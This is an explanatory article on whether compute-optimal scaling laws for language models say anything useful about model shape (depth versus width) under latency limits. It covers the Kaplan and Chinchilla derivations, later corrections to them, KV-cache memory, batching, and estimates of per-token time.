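# Do scaling laws fitted for training compute tell you what shape of model to build under a latency limit?

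## Model shape, training budgets and latency budgets

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a language model's performance from its size and the amount of text used to train it. Researchers train many small models and fit the formula to the results. Developers then use it to plan large training runs that are too expensive to repeat. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) fitted the laws that made the method standard. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) revised them and tested the revision on a model named Chinchilla.

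Both groups wanted to know how to use a fixed amount of training computation. A deployed model also has to return each word quickly and fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Under those limits, the model's internal proportions matter a good deal, and neither group's formula has a term for them.

### Layers, width and the parameter count

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Almost all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's *width*. The vector passes through a sequence of layers, and the number of layers is the model's *depth*. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the vector, so the vector's length stays the same.

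Every layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to make a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, and returns a weighted mix of their values. Several *heads* do this in parallel, and a fourth matrix combines their results. The feed-forward block, or MLP, processes each token separately. It widens the vector (to four times its original width in the standard design), applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the vector back.

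The parameters are the numbers in these matrices, which training adjusts. A matrix that maps a vector of length *w* to another of length *w* holds *w*² numbers, so the four attention matrices hold 4*w*². The two feed-forward matrices measure *w* by 4*w* each and add 8*w*². Summing over the layers gives the formula that Kaplan and colleagues used for the parameter count N:

N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

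The formula leaves out the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, because Kaplan and colleagues got much cleaner trends without it. It is still accurate enough for large models. The blog Made of Bugs lists GPT-3 as having 96 layers of width 12,288. The formula gives 174 billion parameters for those dimensions, close to the usual figure of 175 billion.

The factor of 12 comes from a feed-forward block with two matrices that stretches the vector fourfold. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind authors, explains that many newer models, including LLaMA and DeepSeek, use a gated block with three matrices. If the gated block also stretches the vector fourfold, the layer has 16*w*² parameters, and the MLP-to-attention ratio (feed-forward parameters divided by attention parameters) rises from 2 to 3. A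 smaller stretch of 8/3 brings the total back to 12*w*².

The formula makes N proportional to depth and to the square of width, so a builder can halve the number of layers at a constant N by making the model about 1.4 times as wide. Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, trained two models of similar size but different shape. One has 24 layers of width 2048, which the formula puts at 1.21 billion parameters. The other has 12 layers of width 3072, or 1.36 billion. Both could be called "1B" models, although the second is about an eighth larger.

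The *shape* of a model is how its parameters are divided among number of layers, width, attention heads and feed-forward size. The *aspect ratio* is width divided by number of layers, which is 85 for the 24-layer model and 256 for the 12-layer one. This ratio is a convenient but incomplete summary of shape. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) criticises earlier work for treating it as the only architectural factor, since the design of the attention heads also affects running speed.

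### Loss and what a scaling law predicts

A scaling law predicts a model's *loss*, its average next-token prediction error on text. The loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. Lower is better, and small differences matter, since a drop of 0.1 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is about 10 percent higher.

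Loss is only a proxy for usefulness. Bian and colleagues found that models with similar loss can differ on tests of reasoning or reading comprehension, so they train several candidates and choose among them by test results.

Three letters recur in the laws. N is the parameter count, D the number of training tokens, and C the training compute in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). A forward pass costs about two operations per parameter per token, and the backward pass that computes the adjustments costs about four more, hence

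C ≈ 6ND

A training budget of 6 × 10²¹ operations is enough to train a model of 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, or one of 10 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The *compute-optimal* split is the one with the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at about 20 tokens per parameter, which for this budget means roughly 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens.

Shape is missing from this accounting because Kaplan and colleagues left out the comparisons between queries and keys, whose compute grows with layers × width × context length. They did so because these comparisons take relatively little compute when the width is far above a twelfth of the context length, as it was in their runs with 1,024 tokens of context. But How To Scale Your Model calculates that the comparisons take up most of the training compute once the context exceeds about eight times the width, or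 some 16,000 tokens at width 2048.

### How a model produces an answer

A model first processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, which produces the first token of the reply. Each later token needs its own pass, because the model cannot compute a token before it has the previous one. Within a pass, the layers run in order, because each needs the output of the layer below. A 256-token reply therefore takes 6,144 sequential layer computations in a 24-layer model and 3,072 in a 12-layer model.

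To avoid processing the entire text again at every step, the software keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a store, the *KV cache*, which attention reads at each step. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* gives its size as

2 × bytes per number × head length × key-value heads × layers × tokens

In the plain design, the head length times the number of heads equals the width. The cache therefore grows with layers × width, while the parameter count grows with layers × width². If two models have equal N, the wider and shallower one has the smaller cache. At two bytes per number, the 24-layer model above would store about 197 kilobytes per token, and the 12-layer model about 147 kilobytes.

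When a model serves several conversations at once, the cache can take up about as much memory as the model. LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers of width 5,120, takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the cache for each conversation of 8,192 tokens adds 6.7 gigabytes.

*Grouped-query attention* (GQA) shrinks the cache by letting several query heads share one key-value head. LLaMA 3 8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, which cuts its cache to a quarter. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on speed and quality. They took T5 XXL, a large Google model, merged its key-value heads by averaging them, and trained the result for a further 5 percent of the original training steps. The original model needed 1.51 seconds of chip time per sample and averaged 47.2 on a set of summarisation, translation and question-answering tests. With eight key-value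 heads, the time fell to 0.28 seconds and the score to 47.1. With one, the time was 0.24 seconds and the score 46.6. They tested only models with a separate encoder for the input, which most chatbots today lack, but they expected grouped heads to have a larger advantage over a single shared head in models without an encoder. Grouping the heads doesn't change depth or width, so two models with the same aspect ratio can differ fivefold in speed.

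### Three budgets

Training compute is a one-time budget. Under the approximation C ≈ 6ND, it depends only on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D.

*Per-token latency* is the time to produce one output token for one user, and operators set explicit limits on it. MLPerf, the speed benchmark run by the industry body MLCommons (2026), now includes a test of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 under a tight latency limit. According to NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference*, this test requires five times the minimum token rate of the ordinary server test. For GPT-OSS-120B, another model in the same round, Red Hat reports 99th-percentile server limits of 3 seconds to the first token and 80 milliseconds for each token after it.

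Latency does not depend on D, because training on more tokens changes the values of the parameters but not their number. It does depend loosely on N. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* estimates that the attainable speed of a dense transformer (one that uses all its parameters for every token) falls roughly with the square root of N. By that rule, the 12-layer model of Bian and colleagues should run about 6 percent slower than their slightly smaller 24-layer model. But on one A100 graphics chip, serving one request with a 128-token prompt, the 12-layer model generated 256 tokens in 1.96 seconds and the 24-layer model took 3.61 seconds, or about 8 and 14 milliseconds per token. Both had trained on the same 30 billion tokens, and both averaged 0.52 on the accuracy tests. This single-chip test does not refute Epoch AI's rule, which describes models spread over many chips and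 which Epoch AI itself calls far from exact. The test shows that N alone is a poor guide to latency on a given machine, in large part because layers run one after another.

The memory budget has to cover the parameters, at one or two bytes each in common formats, plus a KV cache for every conversation in progress. The memory needed therefore depends on N, the model's shape and the number of simultaneous conversations.

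That number also separates latency from *throughput*, the tokens produced per second across all users served together. A chip that handles many requests in one batch reads the parameters from memory once for all of them, which raises throughput. Each request also brings its own cache to read, so every user waits longer. How To Scale Your Model works this out for LLaMA 2 13B on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, which together hold 128 gibibytes (GiB) of memory. These are theoretical best cases:

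| KV cache | Requests in batch | Memory needed (GiB) | Time per token (ms) | Throughput (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 1 | 32.7 | 5.0 | 201 |
| Full size | 8 | 79.6 | 12.1 | 659 |
| Full size | 64 | 454.8 | 69.3 | 923 |
| One fifth | 1 | 27.3 | 4.2 | 240 |
| One fifth | 8 | 36.7 | 5.6 | 1,429 |
| One fifth | 64 | 111.8 | 17.0 | 3,757 |

A batch of 64 does not fit on the chips with the full key-value cache, but it does with one key-value head for every five query heads, and each user then gets a token every 17 milliseconds. A latency figure is therefore of little use without the batch size, and a model that is fast for a single user may be a poor choice for a busy server.

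### The question

Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the parameter count N and number of training tokens D that minimise the loss L(N, D) when training compute, 6ND, is fixed at C. Bian and colleagues replaced that single condition with upper limits on N, D and latency. They still minimise over N and D only, although latency also depends on the model's shape, meaning its number of layers and width. A complete version of the problem would minimise over shape as well. The question of which conclusions from the training problem still hold in the deployment problem has three parts.

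The loss predicted by L(N, D) may not carry over to a model built under a strict latency limit. The limit does not itself change a finished model's loss, but it may push a builder well outside the shapes used for the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues did not study aspect ratio. They relied on earlier work for it and then made their models slightly shallower than that work advised, because shallower models ran faster on their hardware. Their curve therefore describes models of roughly those proportions.

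The recommended model size and token count may not carry over to a latency limit. Twenty tokens per parameter is the optimal ratio when training compute is fixed, so that a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Without that constraint, there is no reason to expect the same ratio to be best. Developers already depart from it by *overtraining*, which means training on many more tokens per parameter than the compute-optimal amount. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,900 per parameter.

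The last question is whether the finding that shape hardly matters carries over to a latency limit. Kaplan and colleagues held the parameter count fixed, varied the aspect ratio by a factor of 40 and saw the loss change by a few percent. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600. On their fitted curve, doubling the parameter count lowers the loss by only about 5 percent, so a 3 percent gap is equivalent to having nearly 50 percent more parameters. Under a latency limit, the choice of shape therefore depends on how much the loss rises for each millisecond saved, not on speed alone.

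## How Kaplan and Hoffmann derived their laws from a fixed training budget

Both groups fitted a curve to the losses of their training runs, then looked for the point on it with the lowest loss for a given training compute C. A developer with a latency limit can use the curve without choosing that point, so it matters which results come from the fit and which come from the search for that point.

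### The runs behind the 2020 law

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on WebText2, about 23 billion tokens of text from web pages linked on Reddit. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embedding table. A standard run took 250,000 training steps (parameter updates), each on a batch of about 524,000 tokens. The total of 131 billion tokens, nearly six passes over the dataset, brought most models close to *convergence*, where further training hardly lowers the loss.

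At convergence the loss followed a power law in size:

L(N) ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The constant depends on how text is split into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent matters more, and it is so small that halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

### From the curve to a budget rule

Training to convergence is a poor use of compute, because the last passes over the data bring little. To find a better use, Kaplan and colleagues needed the loss as a function of both size and training length. They fitted

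L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

where S is the number of training steps, and N_c and S_c are fitted constants. The first term is the loss the model would reach at convergence, and the second is the extra loss from stopping early.

A run of S steps costs 6NBS operations, where B is the number of tokens per batch. Larger batches make each step more reliable, but beyond a critical size, extra tokens add almost nothing. The critical size turned out to depend only on the loss, and it doubles each time the loss falls by 13 percent.

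The budget comes in at this point. If C is fixed, S must equal C/(6NB), and a larger model gets fewer steps. Raising N therefore lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best compromise, where the second term is about 10 percent of the first (the ratio of the exponents, 0.077/0.76). The most efficient run stops with its loss about 10 percent above the converged value. Keeping the two terms in that proportion as C grows ties the best model size to the budget. The calculation predicts that N grows as C^0.71, and the runs themselves gave

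N ∝ C^0.73

With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about five times larger on about twice as many tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that this rule ignores hardware. They remarked that researchers typically train smaller models for longer than the rule recommends because of hardware constraints. In an appendix, they calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs only 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss, and they added that a smaller model is useful when the cost of inference matters. So by their figures, a builder who needs a somewhat smaller model for speed can train it to the same loss with little extra compute.

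### The shape experiment

To vary the aspect ratio 40-fold, they picked a number of layers and adjusted the width to keep 12 × layers × width² constant. They did the same for the size of the feed-forward block. Changing the number of heads needed no adjustment, since it does not alter N.

The two models whose losses came within 3 percent of each other have aspect ratios of 715 (6 layers of width 4,288) and 33 (48 layers of width 1,600, the shape of OpenAI's GPT-2). The formula gives 1.32 billion parameters for the shallow model and 1.47 billion for the deep one, which corresponds to a 0.8 percent difference in loss on the fitted curve. Kaplan and colleagues used that curve to correct for such differences in size. Their billion-parameter models went as deep as 207 layers of width 768, an aspect ratio of about 4. Only models with fewer than two layers or with extreme proportions clearly departed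 from the trend.

They also checked whether depth helps a model on kinds of text it did not train on. Among models of about 1.5 billion parameters, loss on the training distribution predicted loss on the other datasets regardless of depth.

A related test used recurrent transformers, which run the same layers several times and so gain depth without gaining parameters. They had slightly lower loss than standard transformers with the same number of parameters, but slightly higher loss at equal compute, because the extra depth required more operations.

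The result also depends on leaving the embedding table out of N, since Kaplan and colleagues saw separate trends for models of different depth when they counted it. The table has one row for each of their 50,257 vocabulary entries, and the length of each row equals the model's width. It therefore adds about 215 million parameters to the wider 6-layer model and 80 million to the 48-layer one, bringing the totals to 1.54 and 1.56 billion. A builder with a memory limit has to count those parameters too, and they take up more memory in wider models.

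In their discussion section, Kaplan et al. compare how easily deep and wide models can be split across chips during training. Developers can give each chip some of a deep model's layers, but this eventually forces them to use larger batches. Wide layers split more easily because chips can work on parts of the same layer with less waiting for one another. The same dependence between layers exists when a model answers users.

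*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, cites this weak effect of shape to justify choosing each model's dimensions by computational efficiency and by how evenly the work spreads across GPUs. GPT-3 has an aspect ratio of 128, about four times that of the largest GPT-2.

Shape still has a weak effect on loss. A follow-up paper, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), reports that each kind of data typically has an ideal aspect ratio at fixed N. This ratio is about 5 for images and mathematics, and at least ten times larger for well-tuned language models.

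### What a 3 percent gap is worth

The 3 percent gap stands for nearly 50 percent more parameters because loss responds so slowly to size. On the curve for L(N), a model with N′ parameters has a loss 3 percent lower than one with N parameters when

(N′/N)^0.076 = 1.03, so N′/N = 1.03^(1/0.076) ≈ 1.48

Using 6 layers instead of 48 therefore hurts performance as much as removing a third of the parameters. A 48-layer model with roughly 1 billion parameters would perform as well as the 6-layer one.

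The measurement is not precise enough to settle the parameter equivalent. On the curve, a 1.5-billion-parameter model has a loss of about 2.3 nats, so a 3 percent gap is 0.07 nats. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by about 0.02 nats between runs that differ only in their random starting point. Changing the gap by 0.02 nats in either direction puts the parameter equivalent anywhere from 1.3 to 1.65. In a separate test on a small model, the variation between runs was nearer 0.05 nats, and they advised averaging several runs before trusting smaller differences. A single run would not reveal a shape that raises the loss only as much as removing 10 percent of the parameters would.

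### Three methods for one question

Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues asked the same budget question with larger models. They trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Their main change to the training procedure was to match the learning rate schedule to the length of each run, whereas the 2020 study had used one long schedule for every model. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it gradually over a run. If a run stops before the learning rate has come down, its loss is higher than that of a run planned for the shorter length.

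They estimated the best split between N and D in three ways.

In their most direct method, Hoffmann et al. found the best model size from the training curves. They trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, each with four schedule lengths spanning a factor of 16, and noted which model had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best size grew as C^0.50, where C is training compute.

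In the equal-compute method, Hoffmann et al. set nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations and trained several model sizes on each, so smaller models saw more tokens. At each budget, the loss fell and then rose as model size increased. They fitted a parabola to each of these curves, took its lowest point as the best size, and found that the best size grows as C^0.49, where C is the compute budget.

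The parametric fit takes the final losses from both sets of experiments and puts one formula through all of them:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which stays above zero because nobody can predict text completely. The term with A is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the term with B is the penalty for training on only D tokens.

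The floor E changes how many extra parameters it takes to make up for a bad shape. According to Hoffmann's formula, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with unlimited training data reaches a loss of 2.00, and only 0.31 of that comes from its limited size. Lowering the total by 3 percent means cutting this 0.31 by a fifth, which takes about 1.9 times the parameters. At 10 billion parameters, the same 3 percent takes about 3.4 times. Kaplan's 2020 power law has no floor, so it gives 1.5 times the parameters at every size. If a shallow shape raises loss by the same percentage in large models as in small ones, making up for it takes a larger multiple of the parameters as models grow. The 2020 experiments don't show whether the percentage stays the same in larger models, because they stopped at 1.5 billion parameters.

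### The optimum under a fixed C

The best split follows from the formula in a few lines. With training compute fixed, D = C/(6N), so the loss depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

The A term falls as N grows and the B term rises, because a larger model leaves fewer tokens to train on. The minimum is where the derivative is zero. Multiplied by N, that condition reads

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

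In words, at the best split, one percent more parameters would lower the loss by exactly as much as one percent more tokens. Putting D = C/(6N) back in and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

and D follows as C/(6N). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. With the fitted values, Hoffmann and colleagues obtained exponents of 0.46 for N and 0.54 for D.

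They then applied the three methods to the compute that DeepMind had spent on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. The training curves gave a best size of 67 billion parameters, the equal-compute method 63 billion and the parametric fit 40 billion. They built a model of 70 billion parameters, trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens (20 per parameter), and named it Chinchilla. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly and Gopher 60.0 percent.

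The comparison also gives a sense of what a difference of a few percent in loss can mean. On the Wikitext103 test, Gopher's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 7.75 and Chinchilla's was 7.16, so Chinchilla's loss was about 4 percent lower. Some of that gain came from an improved optimiser, and Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla's larger training set might overlap with the test text. Even so, the gap is only slightly wider than the one between the 6-layer and 48-layer models of 2020.

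### How firmly the runs fix the constants

The 40-billion estimate came from a fitting error. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from their positions and colours in a published plot and refitted the same formula, obtaining E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. These constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the original constants imply about 70, which is inconsistent with the other two methods and with Chinchilla itself.

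The original fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made it stop too early. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed the mistake. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 also overstates the data penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. With the refitted constants, the formula for N gives about 72 billion parameters at Gopher's budget, close to the size of Chinchilla. The refitted values are therefore the better choice for evaluating the 2022 formula today.

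The parameter counts are uncertain too. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated them from the listed layers, widths and heads and found that the results differ from the published counts for all 50 models, by up to 15.2 percent. The published counts mostly match a formula with five attention matrices per layer instead of the standard four. With either count, the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter.

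The equal-compute method has a more serious weakness, which is that it fits parabolas to loss curves that are not true parabolas. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Meta's published runs for Llama 3. Its estimate of the best number of training tokens was about 60 percent higher than the estimate from fitting the whole formula directly. They estimated that this error would waste 6.5 percent of the training budget at the compute of the largest Llama 3 model.

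Extrapolating from a direct fit is uncertain because different constants can fit the same data equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched four published sets of runs for alternative constants that fit the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set, equally good fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

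Extrapolating to a different ratio of tokens to parameters is also risky. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tests how well laws fitted to runs that all share one ratio predict losses at other ratios. The 2022 formula explained 78 percent of the variation in those losses on average, and the 2020 formula 50 percent. A builder who needs a fast model will choose a small N but can still train on a large D, which leads to ratios far from 20.

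### The shapes behind Hoffmann's curve

Hoffmann and colleagues listed the dimensions of all 50 model configurations they trained, and the shapes are similar. The ratio of width to number of layers ranges from 40 to 109, and the feed-forward block is always four times as wide as the model.

| Model | Layers | Width | Aspect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest billion-parameter model of Kaplan and colleagues | 207 | 768 | 4 |
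| Their model with GPT-2's shape | 48 | 1,600 | 33 |
| Lowest ratio listed by Hoffmann and colleagues | 16 | 640 | 40 |
| Chinchilla | 80 | 8,192 | 102 |
| Highest ratio listed by Hoffmann and colleagues | 47 | 5,120 | 109 |
| GPT-3 | 96 | 12,288 | 128 |
| Gopher | 80 | 16,384 | 205 |
| Shallowest billion-parameter model of Kaplan and colleagues | 6 | 4,288 | 715 |

Within this narrow band, shape also changes with size. The configurations below 200 million parameters have aspect ratios of 40 to 64, and those above 9 billion have ratios of 93 to 109. If a higher aspect ratio raises or lowers the loss, the fit has absorbed that effect into A and α, and nobody can separate it out afterwards. A few models on the list are close in size but differ in shape. One with 2.28 billion parameters has 32 layers and an aspect ratio of 72, and another with 2.30 billion has 26 layers and a ratio of 98. Even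 these ratios differ by a factor of less than 1.4, which is too little to draw conclusions about the 12-layer model with a ratio of 256 that Bian, Yan and Venkataraman trained for speed.

At 10²¹ operations, the 2020 rule recommends 4.68 billion parameters and the training-curve method 2.86 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size, deliberately keeping the ratio of depth to width the same, and the smaller one had the lower loss. In their comparison with Gopher, that ratio changed along with N and D, because Chinchilla has the same 80 layers as Gopher but half the width. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size but still runs 80 layers one after another for every token.

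The study that supplied their starting ratio, before they went slightly shallower for speed, was a theoretical one by Levine and colleagues.

### Why the two laws disagreed

The exponents 0.73 and 0.50 lead to very different model sizes at large budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the exponents differed because of the learning-rate schedule, which in Kaplan's 2020 study was far too long for most of the compute-limited runs. They also noted that many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of theirs had more than 500 million.

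Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested the possible causes one at a time. They trained 16 models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, more than 900 runs in all. Starting from a close copy of the 2020 set-up, they corrected one thing after another and fitted N ∝ C^a at every stage. These are the results on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text:

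| Set-up | Exponent a | Best size at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 set-up | 0.84 | 3 trillion |
| Compute of the final layer included | 0.71 | 787 billion |
| Warmup shortened | 0.60 | 292 billion |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 183 billion |
| Batch size and optimiser settings tuned for each model size, constant learning rate | 0.50 | 77 billion |

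The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 by estimating what smaller batches would have achieved. When Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size but left the other two faults in place, they got 0.72, which agrees with the corrected figure.

The final layer turns the model's last vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The 2020 study left this layer out of its compute count, an error of 10 percent for the larger models in this set and about 90 percent for the smallest. Small models therefore appeared to use much less compute than they did.

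Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises from zero. In Kaplan's 2020 experiments it lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. For many small models, that was longer than the best run, so they had to train on far more tokens than they needed just to finish warmup. This made small models appear to need more data than they did, so as budgets grew, the best number of tokens appeared to rise slowly and the best model size quickly. The large batches had a similar effect, since they left the smallest runs with only a few hundred steps.

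Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed learning-rate decay as the reason their law differed from Kaplan's, but it had little effect. Matching the decay to each run moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the final set-up reproduced the 2022 law without any decay. Decay lowered the loss but did not change the best model size much.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reaches a similar answer from the opposite direction, by assuming the 2022 loss formula is true and simulating 20 models of the sizes used in 2020, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. Counting parameters without embeddings, as the 2020 study did, gave an exponent close to 0.73. The paper's correction for the embedding table has it grow with the cube root of N, as happens when width and depth increase in proportion. By the paper's figures, the table makes up half of all parameters when the rest of the model has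 about 10 million.

These three faults do the most harm in small models, and each may fade with scale, as Porian and colleagues note. None concerns model shape. Porian and colleagues used models with aspect ratios between 32 and 64, a range they took from the 2020 study, and the simulation assumed fixed proportions. The work that settled the disagreement over N and D therefore gives a builder no new information about layers and width.

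### Where the training budget enters

The fitted loss function does not include a training budget. Each group measured the loss for many combinations of parameter count N and training tokens D and fitted a surface to the results. The surface gives the same loss for a given N and D regardless of why a builder chose them. The model's shape enters only as an assumption. Hoffmann and colleagues define the size penalty in their derivation using the best possible transformer with N parameters. Porian and colleagues note in a footnote that many different models have the same N, and that in practice they trained a single configuration for each combination of N and D. A builder who picks a very shallow model therefore has to add a penalty that the formula does not include.

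The fixed training budget C enters the derivation through the substitution D = C/(6N), where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Under this constraint, one percent more parameters takes as much compute as one percent more training tokens. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter follows from that equality and the fitted constants. Without the substitution there is no best ratio, because both penalties in the loss keep shrinking as N and D grow. The equality no longer applies once the model is in service, because extra parameters slow its replies and extra training tokens do not. Czech and colleagues observe that the law applies most directly to the largest models, since developers typically overtrain smaller production models on purpose.

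The 2020 finding about shape comes from comparing models with equal N, all trained nearly to convergence, with no fixed training budget. The conclusion that shape hardly matters depends on a budget. Shape does not change training compute under C ≈ 6ND, so a builder can choose any reasonable shape and accept a loss a percent or two higher, which is small beside the improvement from a tenfold increase in C. Under a latency limit, shape also affects running time. Hoffmann and colleagues had already met this trade-off on their own hardware, but they did not report how much time they saved or how much the loss rose.

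## Why two models of equal size run at different speeds

We can use a simple formula for the time per token to estimate how much faster a shallower model runs, and to explain why the gain is large on some machines and almost nothing on others.

### A formula for the time per token

To run a layer, a chip reads the layer's parameters from memory and does arithmetic with them. It can do both at once, so the layer takes about as long as the slower of the two. Engineers call this the roofline model, and *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) applies it to the latency of language models. Two more costs come on top. The software needs time to launch each operation, which is the framework overhead. If several chips share the model, they also have to exchange results within every layer. Together:

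time per token = sum over layers of [max(arithmetic time, memory time) + framework overhead + communication time]

When a chip serves a single user, reading memory takes far longer than arithmetic. Each parameter requires two operations and takes up two bytes at 16-bit precision, so the chip does about one operation for every byte it reads. According to Epoch AI, the H100, a widely used NVIDIA data-centre chip, can do 10¹⁵ operations and read 3.3 × 10¹² bytes per second, or about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Batching narrows this gap because the chip reads the parameters once for all the requests in a batch. By Epoch AI's formula, arithmetic becomes the slower part only beyond about 300 requests, as long as the KV cache is small.

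The time spent reading parameters depends on N and not on shape:

memory time = N × bytes per parameter / memory bandwidth

Halving the number of layers at constant N doubles the time needed to read each layer, so the total reading time stays the same. But it cuts framework overhead by about half, because the software launches about as many operations for a wide layer as for a narrow one. It also halves the number of exchanges between chips.

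### Eight billion parameters in 32 layers or in 16

In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) timed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four NVIDIA chips, with one user at a time. One of the models was Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of width 4,096 and takes up 16.06 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. One of the chips was an H100 with a listed memory bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes per second. At that rate, reading the model's parameters and a KV cache of 2,048 tokens takes at least 4.88 milliseconds.

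The overhead has to be measured. PyTorch, the software Chen used, normally has the CPU launch each operation separately. CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature, records the whole sequence of launches and replays it with a single call, without changing the operations. When Chen switched it on for Qwen-2.5-7B, the time per token on the H100 fell from 14.83 to 11.78 milliseconds, averaged over ten sessions. Chen counts about ten launches in each layer and only three outside the layers, so nearly all of the 3.05 milliseconds saved comes from the model's 28 layers, at about 0.11 milliseconds per layer.

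A 16-layer model with as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B would be about 5,800 wide. The low estimate below uses 0.11 milliseconds of overhead per layer. The high estimate uses 0.35 milliseconds, which counts all of Llama's time above the memory floor as layer overhead. Without CUDA Graphs, Llama took 16.13 milliseconds per token, or 11.25 milliseconds above the floor across its 32 layers.

| Time per token (ms) | 32 layers | 16 layers | Saving |
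|---|---|---|---|
| Memory reads | 4.88 | 4.88 | 0% |
| Overhead, low estimate | 3.52 | 1.76 | 50% |
| **Total, low estimate** | 8.40 | 6.64 | 21% |
| Overhead, high estimate | 11.25 | 5.63 | 50% |
| **Total, high estimate** | 16.13 | 10.51 | 35% |

The upper estimate is probably too high. Chips rarely reach their listed bandwidth (Epoch AI assumes 75 percent of it), and this shortfall slows both shapes equally. The wider model also has a larger output layer, which adds about 0.13 milliseconds with Llama's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens.

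Changing the shape saves more time in smaller models, because the GPU has fewer parameters to read. An A100 can read the parameters of Bian and colleagues' 24-layer model in under 2 milliseconds, so a different shape could reduce almost all of the 14 milliseconds the model took per token. Bian and colleagues found that latency rises linearly with the number of layers at a fixed width, on both the A100 and the smaller A30.

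Slow memory has the opposite effect. The L4, a cheaper chip, reads only 300 gigabytes per second, so memory reads take at least 54 of the 70 milliseconds that Llama 3.1 8B needs per token. On this chip, CUDA Graphs cut Qwen's time per token by 3 percent, and by the low estimate, halving Llama's layers without changing its size would save about the same share.

### Depth always takes time, width only sometimes

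*The Framework Tax* (Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) measured how depth and width affected the running time of BERT variants on an NVIDIA RTX 8000, using the software of the time. BERT is a Google model that processes a text in one pass and does not generate tokens. The standard model, with a width of 768, took 13.6 milliseconds to process a single text of 128 tokens. A model twice as wide, with roughly four times the parameters, took 13.4 milliseconds. The standard model also took 13.4 milliseconds to process four texts at once.

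At small batch sizes, extra width added no latency because the chip finished each operation before the CPU had launched the next one. Extra layers added latency at both small and large batch sizes because each layer gave the CPU more operations to launch. At large batch sizes the chip became the bottleneck, and the latency of wide models then rose faster with each added request. Wide models also reached this bottleneck at smaller batch sizes.

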